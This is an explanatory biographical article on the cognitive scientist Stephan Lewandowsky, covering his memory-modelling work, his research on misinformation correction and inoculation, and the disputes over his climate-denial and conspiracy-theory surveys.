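# Stephan Lewandowsky: a cognitive scientist's career from memory research to misinformation and democracy

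## Who is Stephan Lewandowsky, and how has his career run?

Stephan Lewandowsky (born in Berlin on 3 June 1958) is a British-Australian cognitive scientist and a professor at the University of Bristol. He is best known for studying why people hold on to false beliefs, such as news stories that reporters have since corrected, denials of climate science and myths about vaccines. He began his career by writing computer simulations of human memory. Much of his recent work examines how social media platforms, and lately AI systems that write political messages, affect democracy. His surveys linking the rejection of climate science to belief in conspiracy theories drew years of attacks from climate sceptics. He has also advised European policy makers, and a 2020 report on technology and democracy, of which he was first author, helped shape EU digital legislation, according to the British Academy's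 *Professor Stephan Lewandowsky FBA*.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread knowing it to be false. A man who passes on a vaccine myth he believes is spreading misinformation, while the person who invented the myth to sell a rival cure was spreading disinformation. Calling something disinformation therefore requires some evidence of what the speaker knew.

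Computational models of memory also run through his career. A computational model of memory is a computer program or set of equations that stores and retrieves items as people would if a particular theory were right. A researcher gives the model the same list of words that volunteers have learned and compares its recall errors with theirs. If people often swap neighbouring words and the model never does, something in the theory is wrong. In an older profile at the University of Bristol, Lewandowsky described his whole method as trying to understand the mind "by writing computer simulations of our memory and decision-making processes".

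### Toronto, Oklahoma and Perth

Lewandowsky earned a BA from Washington College in Chestertown, Maryland, in 1980, then an MA (1981) and a PhD (1985) from the University of Toronto. His doctoral supervisor was Bennet Murdock, who built mathematical models of memory. His thesis was on priming in recognition memory, in which encountering one item makes a related item easier to recognise.

The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, of which he is a member, keeps the fullest dated record of his next posts, *Curriculum Vitae Professor Dr Stephan Lewandowsky*. He went to the University of Western Australia (UWA) in Perth on a research fellowship in 1987-88 and returned to Toronto as an associate scientist for 1988-89. The University of Oklahoma hired him as an assistant professor in 1990 and promoted him to associate professor in 1994. He returned to UWA as an associate professor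 in 1995, became a full professor in 2000 and stayed until 2013. In 1998 he made his first visit to the University of Potsdam, outside Berlin, as a visiting professor, and in 2004-05 he was deputy head of UWA's psychology school.

His research broadened in Perth. A news release from the University of Western Australia (2007) describes him as head of its Cognitive Science Laboratory and a speaker at a symposium on terrorism, torture and the media. By then he had found that people sometimes continue to accept the first account of an event after reading details that contradict it. He also continued his memory research, holding an Australian grant from 2008 to 2010 with Klaus Oberauer, Simon Farrell and Gordon Brown (University of Western Australia, *Time and Updating of Memory*).

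Two of those three, who had helped him model memory, also worked with him after he turned to politics. Oberauer co-wrote the surveys on conspiracy theories and the rejection of science, and Brown was first author of a 2022 paper with Lewandowsky on social norms and polarization. The change of subject was therefore less of a break than his paper titles might suggest.

### Bristol, with a second base in Germany

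Lewandowsky moved to Bristol in the spring of 2013 and still holds the chair in cognitive psychology there. UWA kept him on as an honorary professor.

The University of Potsdam has made Lewandowsky an honorary professor in its faculty of human sciences, a German title for distinguished outsiders who do not hold a regular chair. Before that, he was a visiting professor there from 2022, according to the Leopoldina's *Professor Dr Stephan Lewandowsky*. A university staff page, *Prof. Stephan Lewandowsky, PhD*, uses the equivalent term "guest professor". The notice of the honorary title, in the university's *Universitärer Forschungsschwerpunkt Kognitionswissenschaften*, gives the date as 14 April without a year, but it appears beside a job advertisement with a June 2025 deadline, so the year is probably 2025. Lewandowsky's *Brief biographical sketch* still called the post a guest professorship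 in December 2025, but the British Academy calls it an honorary one, which agrees with the university's notice.

He also held shorter appointments related to government. In 2021 he was a Knowledge Exchange Fellow at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service. In February and March 2024 he held a fellowship in Germany to compare how British and EU politicians talked about the Northern Ireland Protocol, the post-Brexit trade arrangement. According to AIA NRW's *Stephan Lewandowsky*, he expected the British politicians to sound distinctly more populist.

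He has kept up his ties to experimental psychology, mostly through the Psychonomic Society, whose members study memory, perception and thinking. In 2014 he became the society's first digital content editor and blogged regularly about its members' research. The Leopoldina's record lists him on the society's board of directors from 2020 to 2026. It also lists him as chair under both 2023 and 2024, but it is unclear whether he served one term or two.

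### Awards and elections

His early honours funded research time. The Australian Research Council, the country's main public funder of academic research, gave him an Australian Professorial Fellowship, which covers a senior researcher's salary. The Leopoldina dates the fellowship from 2007 to 2011, while REPHRAIN, a British research centre for online harms, gives the end date as 2012 in its profile *Stephan Lewandowsky*.

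The council then gave him a Discovery Outstanding Researcher Award. REPHRAIN and his own biography at Shaping Tomorrow's World, a blog he wrote for, date it to 2011, while the Leopoldina gives 2012 to 2014 and the Humboldt Foundation gives 2012. These awards came with the council's project grants. The University of Queensland (2011) celebrated an award to one of its own researchers, part of a three-year grant, on 1 November 2011. Lewandowsky's award was most likely announced in the same round, with funding starting the following January, which would explain the different dates.

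Lewandowsky received a Royal Society Wolfson Research Merit Award when he moved to Britain in 2013, and held it until 2018. The scheme topped up salaries to help British universities attract leading scientists from abroad or keep the ones they had, so the award reflects how much Bristol wanted him as well as what he had achieved.

The Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, an American body that promotes the scientific examination of fringe claims, made Lewandowsky a fellow in 2015. The Association for Psychological Science and Britain's Academy of Social Sciences did the same in 2017.

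Lewandowsky won the Humboldt Research Award in 2019, which recognises a scholar's entire record. The Humboldt Foundation, which the German government funds to bring foreign researchers to Germany, gives up to 100 of these awards a year across all disciplines. *Programme Information Humboldt Research Award* lists the criteria as discoveries, theories or insights with a significant impact on the scholar's own field and beyond it. The foundation also expects winners to keep producing work at that level. The award now carries €80,000 and the option of a research stay of up to a year. Lewandowsky's host was Ralph Hertwig, who studies human decision-making at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The funding began in June 2020, and the two have since published together on how platforms should handle harmful misinformation.

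Germany's Leopoldina elected Lewandowsky in 2022, and the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected him in 2026. Both academies choose members for distinction in research over a career. The citation-data company Clarivate has put him on its list of highly cited researchers every year since 2022, which it says includes fewer than 0.1% of the world's researchers. Citation counts include citations by critics. Election and high citation counts are weak evidence that any particular study of his is right, including the climate studies.

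### JitsuVAX

Two European grants paid for much of his work after 2021. The first was JitsuVAX, which the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme funded from April 2021. Lewandowsky coordinated it from Bristol, with teams at Cambridge, Turku in Finland, Erfurt in Germany, Coimbra in Portugal and Sherbrooke in Canada, and at a regional health observatory in France. The project's purpose was to train doctors, nurses and other health workers to answer patients who repeat false claims about vaccines.

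The name comes from jiu-jitsu, in which a fighter uses an opponent's force. In conversation, this means working with the motive behind a belief. The project's researchers sorted anti-vaccination arguments into 62 themes and traced these to 11 "attitude roots", among them fear, political worldview and religious concerns, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. From this they built the empathetic refutational interview, in which a health worker affirms the attitude root before correcting the misconception. With a patient who fears side effects, for instance, the doctor might first agree that it makes sense to be careful about what goes into one's body, then explain why this particular fear is mistaken.

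The team first tested the method on vaccine-hesitant members of the public, in four randomized experiments reported in *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* (Holford, Schmid, Fasce and colleagues, 2024). CORDIS describes those tests as successful.

Teaching it to health workers proved harder. For *A randomized controlled trial of empathetic refutational learning with health care professionals* (2025), the researchers recruited British and Finnish health workers online. According to the abstract, they randomly assigned 167 to short text scenarios of such interviews and 180 to a control group. The scenarios led participants to use more affirmations when they discussed vaccines, but the researchers concluded that health workers need additional training material for refutations, the half of the technique that deals with the false claim.

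*A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* compared the new interview with motivational interviewing, an older counselling method in which the clinician draws out a patient's own reasons for change. After training, physicians talked to 334 patients who were hesitant about vaccines against influenza or HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. The new method improved patients' attitudes and willingness to be vaccinated more than motivational interviewing did, but a greater share of the motivational interviewing group scheduled an appointment.

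Vaccines Today's *Vaccine conversations* (2025) describes the JitsuVAX training as "proven to increase vaccine appointment bookings". That is too generous if it means the training is superior to the older method, which did better on appointments. Booking an appointment is closer to getting vaccinated than having a more favourable attitude is.

The project's end date is slightly uncertain. Bristol's records and JitsuVAX's *The Annual Report 2024* (2024) give March 2025, but Vaccines Today says it ran for four and a half years and ended in September 2025. A six-month extension would explain the difference.

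### PRODEMINFO

The second grant, PRODEMINFO (Protecting the Democratic Information Space in Europe), was an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research. The ERC awards these grants to individual established researchers for ambitious projects of their own design, and excellence is the only criterion. It made 209 awards in the 2020 round, worth €507 million. The University of Bristol announced that it had received six of them, including Lewandowsky's, which was worth €2.5 million. His project began on 1 October 2021.

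The grant's starting premise was that a politician can gain from saying something untrue. According to its official summary, CORDIS's *Tools to protect democracy from populism*, some populist politicians state obvious falsehoods to show contempt for the establishment's norm of honesty, and their supporters take this as a sign of authenticity. If so, a fact-check does not address the politician's appeal, because supporters are not judging the statement by its accuracy.

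The project had three aims. The first was to understand current misinformation in Europe and how it connects to people's unspoken ideas of what truth is. The second was to write countermessages to suit those different ideas, for example by addressing a politician's authenticity instead of a claim's accuracy. These messages would draw on inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading claim or technique before they meet it. The third was to test the messages at scale on social media.

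The early stages ran late because hiring took longer than planned, and the first analysis of political language was extended from 12 months to 24. Losing access to Twitter data was a larger problem. Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022, and in April 2023 it ended the free data access that academic researchers relied on. The team had downloaded large collections of tweets in anticipation, which protected the work on language. The third aim was harder to protect because it required experiments on Twitter itself. The project's first progress report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, stated that the remaining work would need "considerable redesign".

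The partners changed too. MediaWell's *Job Opportunity* (2022) lists Bristol, Potsdam and Graz University of Technology in Austria. PRODEMINFO's own site, *Protecting the Democratic Information Space in Europe*, lists the University of Konstanz in Germany instead of Graz.

PRODEMINFO's funding was due to end on 30 September 2026. Neither CORDIS nor the University of Bristol's *Professor Stephan Lewandowsky* records an extension, and Bristol lists no later grant. In December 2025, he listed other funders including the Volkswagen Foundation, the UK's public research agency, the Mercury Project of the American Social Science Research Council, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Google also owns YouTube, a platform of the kind he studies.

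## How did memory research lead him to study misinformation?

Lewandowsky's early research dealt with serial order, which is how people store a new sequence, such as a phone number, and recall it in the right order. Psychologists usually study this with a serial recall task, in which volunteers see or hear a short list of letters, digits or words and then repeat it from the beginning. Hurlstone explains in *Serial Recall* that accuracy drops steeply after the first item and rises slightly at the last. When people misplace an item, they usually put it close to its correct position.

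In *Memory for Serial Order* (1989), Lewandowsky and Murdock modelled a list as a chain in which each item cues the next. Lewandowsky and Simon Farrell later built a model without a chain, which they published in 2002 as SOB ("serial order in a box") and revised over the next decade.

### How SOB stores a list

Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling working memory*, give the equations for a late version of SOB. It is a small neural network with two layers. One layer has 150 units and holds the current item, as a pattern of +1s and −1s. The other has 16 units and holds a pattern for the item's position in the list. A grid of connections, W, joins every position unit to every item unit. To store an item, the program changes the whole grid:

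ΔW = η · v · pᵀ

Here v is the item pattern, p is the position pattern and η (eta) is the strength of storage. The small T means that p is written as a row, so the multiplication produces a grid.

Suppose a toy network stores an item v = (1, −1, 1) at a position p = (1, −1), with η = 1. Multiplying each item value by each position value gives six connections: 1 and −1 for the first item unit, −1 and 1 for the second, and 1 and −1 for the third. To recall the item, the program multiplies each unit's connections by the position values and adds the results. This gives (2, −2, 2), which is twice the original item.

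Storing a second item changes the same six connections. A position cue then retrieves a blend of its own item and parts of the other one, and the program must pick the known item that the blend most resembles. Neighbouring positions have overlapping patterns, so when the program makes a mistake, it tends to pick an item from a neighbouring position, as people do.

The strength η varies from item to item. Before storing an item, the program cues the grid with the new position and measures how well the result matches the incoming item. A close match means that the item adds little, and the program stores it weakly. Farrell and Lewandowsky called this novelty-gated encoding. If M is the match, and each item stays on screen for at least half a second or so, the 2012 settings give

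η = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.0033 × (1000 − M)))

For the first letter of a list the grid is empty, so M is 0 and the strength, η, is 0.96. Two ordinary consonants in the model share half their pattern, which gives a score of 75 out of 150. Neighbouring positions also overlap by half, or 8 out of 16 if every value in the position patterns is +1 or −1. For the second letter, M is therefore about 580 (0.96 × 75 × 8), and η falls to 0.80. The third letter resembles both earlier letters, and η falls to 0.68. Consonants that sound alike share more of their pattern, so their three strengths are 0.96, 0.69 and 0.57.

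The first items end up strongest without the programmer having to assume it, and lists of similar-sounding letters are harder to recall, as they are for people. After recalling an item, the program subtracts it from the grid, using the same equation with a minus sign, so it doesn't give the same answer again.

SOB was also the only model to predict that people would recall distinct items better from a list that mixed them with similar-sounding items than from a list of distinct items only. In the model, the similar-sounding items are weakly stored, so they compete less. Farrell and Lewandowsky confirmed this prediction in 2003.

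Later experiments counted against the mechanism. Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2022) report three in *Evidence Against Novelty-Gated Encoding in Serial Recall*, and SOB's predictions failed in all of them. In one, 31 people memorized lists of five words. SOB predicted that they would recall the third word 13 percentage points more often if it came before the two words that sounded like it instead of after them. The actual difference was about 2 points, with a plausible range from −1 to 6. Lewandowsky was not an author, but two of his main modelling partners were, and they wrote in the closing discussion, "It is now time to consider retiring the idea."

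### Interference or decay

Lewandowsky used these models to make a broader claim about why people forget things within seconds. In SOB, people forget because of interference, which occurs when other material is stored on the same connections. Time by itself does not cause forgetting in the model, whereas many textbooks say that a memory decays with time unless the person rehearses it.

In *Interference-based forgetting in verbal short-term memory*, Lewandowsky, Geiger and Oberauer (2008) tested the two ideas by having people say words aloud while they held a list in memory. Saying several different words caused forgetting, but repeating one word for the same length of time did not. If memories faded with time, the two conditions should have caused similar forgetting. Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown (2009) then made the general case against decay in *No temporal decay in verbal short-term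 memory*. Gordon Brown's own model, SIMPLE, also has no decay. In it, items are harder to recall when they are crowded together in time.

The main objection, made by Pierre Barrouillet and his colleagues, is that memories do decay, but people refresh them whenever their attention is briefly free. If so, an experiment in which time passes without forgetting would show only that the refreshing worked. They also had evidence that longer distracting tasks led to poorer recall. In *Further evidence for temporal decay in working memory* (2011), their reply to Lewandowsky and Oberauer, they conceded that this result was not direct evidence of decay. They still defended decay, and pointed out that the rival explanation was not yet a model in the strict sense.

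The 2012 version of SOB uses free moments to remove the distracting words from the grid, whereas Barrouillet's theory uses them to refresh the list. In *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* (2012), Ecker and Lewandowsky report that SOB fitted the main experimental results at least as well as a computer version of Barrouillet's theory. They also complained that decay theories stated only in words are too flexible to test, because programmers could turn the best-known one into at least 144 models with widely differing predictions. *Evidence Against Decay in Verbal Working Memory* (2013) adds that many earlier experiments had mixed up the passage of time with time pressure, and that time pressure was what affected recall.

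The interference account has held up better than SOB's storage rule. Without novelty-gated encoding, it needs a new explanation for why repeating one word is harmless, but the 2022 paper offers a simple one, that a person needs to hold a word in mind only once to say it four times. The argument against decay mostly concerns lists of words and letters held for seconds and does not rule out decay in other kinds of memory.

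### The Iraq War study

Memories do not fade in an interference model, so the model must include some way to remove outdated material. A retracted news story poses a loosely similar problem on a much larger scale, because a reader who has stored a claim and later learns that it was wrong must somehow stop using it. Lewandowsky did not derive his work on misinformation from SOB's equations, but he did the two kinds of research side by side for years.

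His first large study of misinformation came a year after the first SOB paper. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, news outlets often published reports that officials corrected within days. For *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation* (2005), Lewandowsky, Werner Stritzke, Klaus Oberauer and Michael Morales surveyed 872 people at universities in three countries between mid-April and early May 2003. The survey covered 12 events. Four were true, four were ones the media had reported and then retracted, such as the execution of allied prisoners of war by Iraqi forces, and four were ones the researchers had invented. Participants rated on a scale from 0 to 4 whether they remembered each event and whether it was true. Later in the questionnaire, they rated how sure they were that each claim had been retracted.

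| | United States | Australia | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 302 | 158 | 412 |
| Destroying weapons of mass destruction as a reason for the war (0 = not at all important, 4 = extremely important) | 3.14 | 2.38 | 1.96 |
| Link between certainty of a retraction and belief in the claim (standardized coefficient) | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.42 |
| Falsely remembered that such weapons had been found | 34% | 17% | 5% |

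The third row matters most. In Germany and Australia, people who were surer of a retraction believed the claim less. The American sample showed no such link. The researchers then looked only at people who remembered the retracted events and knew about the retractions. The 62 Americans in this group still rated the claims as true on average, while the 50 Germans rated them as false. The 29 Australians also leaned towards false, but there were too few of them to be sure.

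Lewandowsky and colleagues thought the reason was suspicion. They scored people as more suspicious the less those people accepted that the war was about destroying weapons of mass destruction. Across the three samples, knowing about a retraction lowered belief in the retracted claim only among suspicious people. Adding separate terms for each country explained just 4% more of the variation in belief.

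This fits earlier laboratory work in which mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence only if they had reason to distrust the motives for presenting it. But the survey cannot separate general suspicion from opposition to the war. The researchers meant the items to be politically balanced, yet all four retracted claims either reported a coalition success or made the Iraqi government look bad, so opponents of the war had a motive to stop believing them anyway. A better test would have included retracted claims that suited the war's opponents. The participants were volunteers at a few universities, with average ages in the low to mid-twenties, so the percentages are weak evidence about whole nations.

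About two thirds of the American sample did not believe that the weapons had been found, and a sixth of the Australians did. A 2007 news release from the University of Western Australia exaggerated the difference by stating that only Americans continued to believe it. The same release announced a five-year Australian Research Council grant for Lewandowsky to study why people go on believing information after seeing evidence against it. The grant's dates match those of his Professorial Fellowship, so that award probably paid for his change of subject.

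### Why corrections only partly work

People go on relying on a claim after someone has corrected it, even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Lewandowsky did not discover it. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read about a jewellery theft and then learned that the suspect had an alibi. Nearly all of them could recall the alibi, but they kept drawing conclusions as if the suspect were guilty. They stopped when the story named another culprit. A retraction alone leaves part of the story unexplained, and people seem to prefer a false explanation to none.

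Ullrich Ecker, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, became Lewandowsky's main partner in this work. In a 2010 paper with David Tang, they tried warning people in advance. A general reminder that the media do not always check facts did little. A specific explanation of the continued influence effect helped more, and adding an alternative explanation of the events helped more still, but no combination removed the effect. In 2011 they varied how strongly people learned the false claim and its correction, for example by repeating one or the other. Strong corrections reduced the influence of strongly learned claims, but even a strong correction left some influence from a weakly learned one. They reproduced this pattern with a small computational model, a method Lewandowsky had used in his memory research.

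Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies in 2020 and found that corrections did not completely undo the influence of misinformation, but that the remaining influence was small on average.

Lewandowsky, Ecker, Seifert, Norbert Schwarz and John Cook reviewed the research in *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2012), a long paper aimed partly at journalists, teachers and health workers. One of its examples was the false claim that vaccines cause autism. In 2002, after the media had widely reported that the claim was unsupported, 20% to 25% of the public still believed it, and another 39% to 53% thought the evidence was equal on both sides. Based on the experiments, Lewandowsky and his colleagues recommended warning people before mentioning a false claim, giving them an alternative explanation, and keeping the rebuttal short.

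### The Debunking Handbook and backfire effects

Cook, who ran the climate website Skeptical Science, and Lewandowsky had put much of this advice into a free booklet, *The Debunking Handbook*, in 2011. Debunking means correcting a false claim after people have encountered it. The handbook warned that a clumsy correction could backfire and strengthen the belief in three ways. Repeating a myth could make it more familiar and so more believable, giving too many counterarguments could make a simple myth more attractive, and threatening someone's worldview could make them hold the belief more firmly. The handbook therefore advised readers to lead with the facts and keep the myth out of the headline.

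This was a common view at the time, and Schwarz (2017) was still warning that lists of myths and facts can leave people "all the more convinced that their erroneous beliefs are correct".

The evidence was weaker than the advice suggested. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 Americans, and in 2019 reported no reliable backfire on any of them. Lewandowsky also found evidence against the familiarity warning in a 2017 experiment with Ecker and Joshua Hogan. Corrections that repeated the false claim worked better than corrections that avoided it, probably because readers could see exactly what was wrong.

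The 2020 edition, which Lewandowsky wrote with Cook, Ecker and 19 other researchers, took back much of the warning. It described backfire effects as rare and told readers not to avoid debunking for fear of them. It also changed its advice on how to structure a correction, which should now state the fact, warn that a myth is coming, mention the myth once, explain how it misleads, and then state the fact again. A later experiment by Ecker, Caitlin Sharkey and Briony Swire-Thompson, *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), again failed to produce the familiarity effect.

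The revision is to his credit, but the first edition had turned a tentative laboratory result into firm advice for the public. People who followed it may have left myths unanswered for no good reason. Both editions gave sound advice to lead with the fact and explain the error.

### Inoculation

If misinformation still influences people after it is corrected, it makes sense to reach them before they encounter it. Inoculation, also called prebunking, warns people in advance and explains how the claim or technique misleads. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines, and Ecker and Lewandowsky's 2010 warnings were already close to it. In 2017 Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker explained to people how the tobacco industry had used fake experts, then showed them a misleading petition against the scientific consensus on climate change. The explanation largely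 protected them from the petition's influence, although it had not mentioned climate.

This suggested that a lesson about one technique could work against many claims. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists at the University of Cambridge, had been testing the same idea with online games. They worked with Lewandowsky and others, including a researcher at Google's Jigsaw unit, to make five short videos about scapegoating, emotional language, false choices, incoherent arguments and personal attacks. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022) reported six randomized experiments with a total of 6,464 people. Those who watched the videos became better at recognizing the techniques and telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

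They also ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube and, within a day, asked viewers to identify the technique in a sample headline. Among 22,632 participants, those who had seen the ads did about 5% better than those who had not. That is a small gain, but a short advertisement is cheap and can reach millions of people. The question tested only whether people recognized a technique, so the result does not show whether anyone went on to believe or share less misinformation.

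Critics also worried that a simple test may count it as success when someone catches all the fake headlines by calling every headline false. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites recent studies in which inoculation may have made people more likely to call headlines false, whether or not they were. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, distinguishes between how well people tell true from false and how readily they say "false" in general.

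In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025; in print February 2026) applied signal detection theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the paper a direct rebuttal to an earlier re-analysis, which covered only eight studies. It is good evidence against the charge that inoculation merely makes people cynical, but Lewandowsky and van der Linden were both authors and had a stake in the answer.

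Spotting manipulation is also different from knowing what is true, because some true headlines use emotional language and some false ones don't. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024), Gordon Pennycook, Lewandowsky and colleagues tested this in five studies with 7,286 people, using headlines based on real true and false news. Inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people notice the manipulation, but it helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when the researchers combined it with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether a headline is true.

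This doesn't necessarily contradict the meta-analysis. In many inoculation experiments, the unreliable items use the techniques taught in the lesson, so people can answer correctly just by recognizing the technique. On real social media, unreliability and the use of these techniques coincide less often, so the 2024 result is probably the better guide there. The 12-country climate study gives another reason for modest expectations. A lesson on judging accuracy made people slightly better at recognizing false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but didn't clearly improve how they judged other kinds of statement.

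A good score straight after a lesson means little if people then forget the lesson. Of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 measured the effect immediately. Rakoen Maertens, Roozenbeek, Lewandowsky, van der Linden and colleagues followed people for longer in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), which reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Texts and videos could protect people for a month, while the protection from a game faded faster. How long protection lasted depended mainly on how well people remembered the lesson, and brief reminders prolonged it by strengthening that memory.

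## What did he find about climate denial and conspiracy theories, and what was disputed?

In the Iraq War study, suspicious people were better at discounting false reports. Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Gignac (2013) cited that result in their paper on climate science, *NASA Faked the Moon Landing—Therefore, (Climate) Science Is a Hoax*, as evidence that scepticism helps people tell true from false. Opponents of climate science usually call themselves sceptics, but the three researchers distinguished scepticism from the rejection of science, meaning the dismissal of well-established results for unscientific reasons.

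Lewandowsky and his colleagues were interested in climate because public concern was falling in some countries while the evidence of risk was growing. Blogs had also become influential. According to the researchers, one sceptical blogger, Steve McIntyre of Climate Audit, had triggered several congressional investigations. McIntyre later became one of their most persistent critics.

### The moon-landing survey

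Lewandowsky and his colleagues suspected that rejection of climate science was linked to conspiracist ideation, a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. Someone who rejects climate science might believe that climate scientists are plotting together only because it conveniently explains why nearly all of them accept it. To measure the broader tendency, the researchers therefore left out conspiracy theories about climate and AIDS and used twelve others, on subjects such as the deaths of John F. Kennedy and Princess Diana, the 9/11 attacks and the moon landings.

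Between August and October 2010, eight blogs that supported mainstream climate science posted a link to the questionnaire. The team also approached five sceptical or sceptic-leaning blogs, but none posted it. The researchers kept 1,145 of the 1,377 responses after removing incomplete or implausible ones and all those from any internet address that had sent more than one.

Participants rated most statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model. This method estimates each attitude from several questions, allows for random error in the answers, and estimates how well one attitude predicts another when the others are held constant.

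Free-market views were by far the best predictor of whether people accepted climate science. People who scored one standard deviation higher on support for unregulated markets scored 0.77 standard deviations lower on acceptance of climate science. For conspiracist ideation the figure was only 0.21, although the paper's title emphasized that link. Conspiracist ideation was the slightly stronger predictor of rejecting two medical facts, that HIV causes AIDS and that smoking causes lung cancer, at 0.55 compared with 0.49 for free-market views.

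Lewandowsky explains the stronger link, between free-market beliefs and climate denial, by saying that people who cherish free markets fear what governments might do about climate change. In *From conspiracy theories to climate denial*, a question-and-answer session with readers of The Conversation, he said that such people object less to cutting emissions when it is presented as an opportunity for the nuclear industry.

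### The first objections

The paper and its data were available online by August 2012, months before the journal printed it, and critics examined the data closely. Many objected to the sample. One reader of Climate Audit calculated that, on average, only about 15% of respondents disagreed with the statements about human-caused warming. Lewandowsky and his colleagues had acknowledged that their volunteers might not represent the general population, and answered that they wanted to study people who take part in the climate debate. That aim is reasonable, but sceptics who read blogs hostile to scepticism may not be typical of sceptics in the debate either.

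Other critics suspected that supporters of climate science had faked answers by posing as ridiculous sceptics. Tom Curtis, who wrote for Cook's website Skeptical Science and was not a climate sceptic, thought at least ten respondents had probably been trying to "scam the survey". According to Climate Audit's *Anatomy of the Lewandowsky Scam* (2012), he concluded that the paper had "no data worth interpreting" on conspiracy theories. In Climate Audit's *Lewandowsky's Fake Results* (2012), McIntyre removed the answers he found most suspicious. Among the remaining respondents, one climate sceptic and four people who accepted climate science believed that the moon landings were staged.

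Lewandowsky and his colleagues had anticipated the charge in the paper. They argued that pranks would only have added noise unless many respondents had coordinated their answers, and that the results held when they removed outliers. The argument about noise is weak because people who mock sceptics share a stereotype of them, so their prank answers could push the results in the same direction without coordination. Removing outliers is a better answer, though it depends on which answers count as outliers.

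Only a handful of respondents believed the moon landing was faked, which is a serious problem for the paper's title. It matters less for the main analysis, which added up agreement with many theories. But when almost everyone rejects the theories, much of the variation is between people who "disagree" and people who "strongly disagree", and calling the first group conspiracy-minded is a stretch.

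### The American panel

By the time the blogs began discussing the first paper, the team had surveyed a sample that avoided some of these problems. In June 2012 a survey company recruited 1,001 US residents, weighted to represent the population. For *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* (2013), Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer kept only people who answered every question and passed an attention check. They added questions about childhood vaccination and genetically modified (GM) food, measured conservatism separately from free-market views, and offered a neutral answer. This time 77 people agreed that the moon landings were staged, and 200 agreed that climate change was a hoax by corrupt scientists.

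The table gives the correlations between attitudes in the two surveys. A correlation of −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which one attitude falls as the other rises, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| | Blog visitors (1,145) | US panel (1,001) |
|---|---|---|
| Free-market views and acceptance of climate science | −0.87 | −0.67 |
| Conspiracist ideation and acceptance of climate science | −0.20 | −0.09 |
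| Conspiracist ideation and acceptance of HIV and smoking facts | −0.54 | not in this analysis |
| Conspiracist ideation and acceptance of vaccines | not asked | −0.52 |
| Conspiracist ideation and acceptance of GM food | not asked | −0.13 |
| Conspiracist ideation and free-market views | 0.02 | −0.14 |

The panel data confirmed that politics strongly predicts rejection of climate science, but showed that this pattern doesn't extend to science in general. Neither free-market views nor conservatism predicted opposition to GM food, although the media had often blamed that opposition on the political left. Once the model separated the two attitudes, free-market supporters were slightly more opposed to vaccines and conservatives slightly more accepting, but the result for conservatives lost significance in a stricter check.

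Conspiracist ideation predicted rejection of all three, but strongly only for vaccines. Its correlation with climate was less than half as large as in the blog survey. *Recurrent Fury* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2015) nevertheless describes the effect as virtually identical in the two surveys, at about 0.20. That figure probably describes the link after adjusting for politics. In the panel, people who believed conspiracy theories leaned slightly to the left, and left-leaning people were more likely to accept climate science, which hid part of the link. The published correlations imply a weight of about −0.19 after adjusting for free-market views and conservatism. Both figures are valid, but the unadjusted correlation is so small that knowing only that an American believes conspiracy theories barely helps predict that person's view of climate science.

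### Dixon and Jones's reanalysis

Ruth Dixon and the Oxford physicist Jonathan Jones reanalysed both surveys. The structural equation models had assumed that the links between attitudes were straight lines. Their 2015 paper, *Conspiracist ideation as a predictor of climate-science rejection*, instead used local regression, which fits a curve to the data piece by piece. They found that the link between conspiracist ideation and views on climate was not a straight line, and concluded that the data did not support the original claim.

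Dixon and Jones's own interpretation was that people who are undecided about conspiracy theories also tend to be undecided about climate change. One of them explained under Climate Audit's post *Jones and Dixon Refute Conspiracy Theorist Lewandowsky* (2015) that they had put this in an early version of their comment, but a referee asked them to remove it. Lewandowsky and his colleagues had advised the editor of *Psychological Science* to reject the comment in a signed review. The editor published it anyway, and Dixon and Jones said they had no objection to a signed review.

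The journal printed a reply alongside it. In his summary on Shaping Tomorrow's World, *The robust relationship between conspiracist cognition and rejection of (climate) science*, Lewandowsky accepted the critics' calculations but disputed their choices. He pointed out that they had looked at two attitudes at a time, with a method that does not correct for measurement error, so the links they found were about a third as strong as his. He argued that his own method could handle the lopsided blog sample. He also objected that, after seeing the data, they had removed 35 panel members who answered "neutral" throughout. The simple correlation in the panel lost statistical significance only after that removal.

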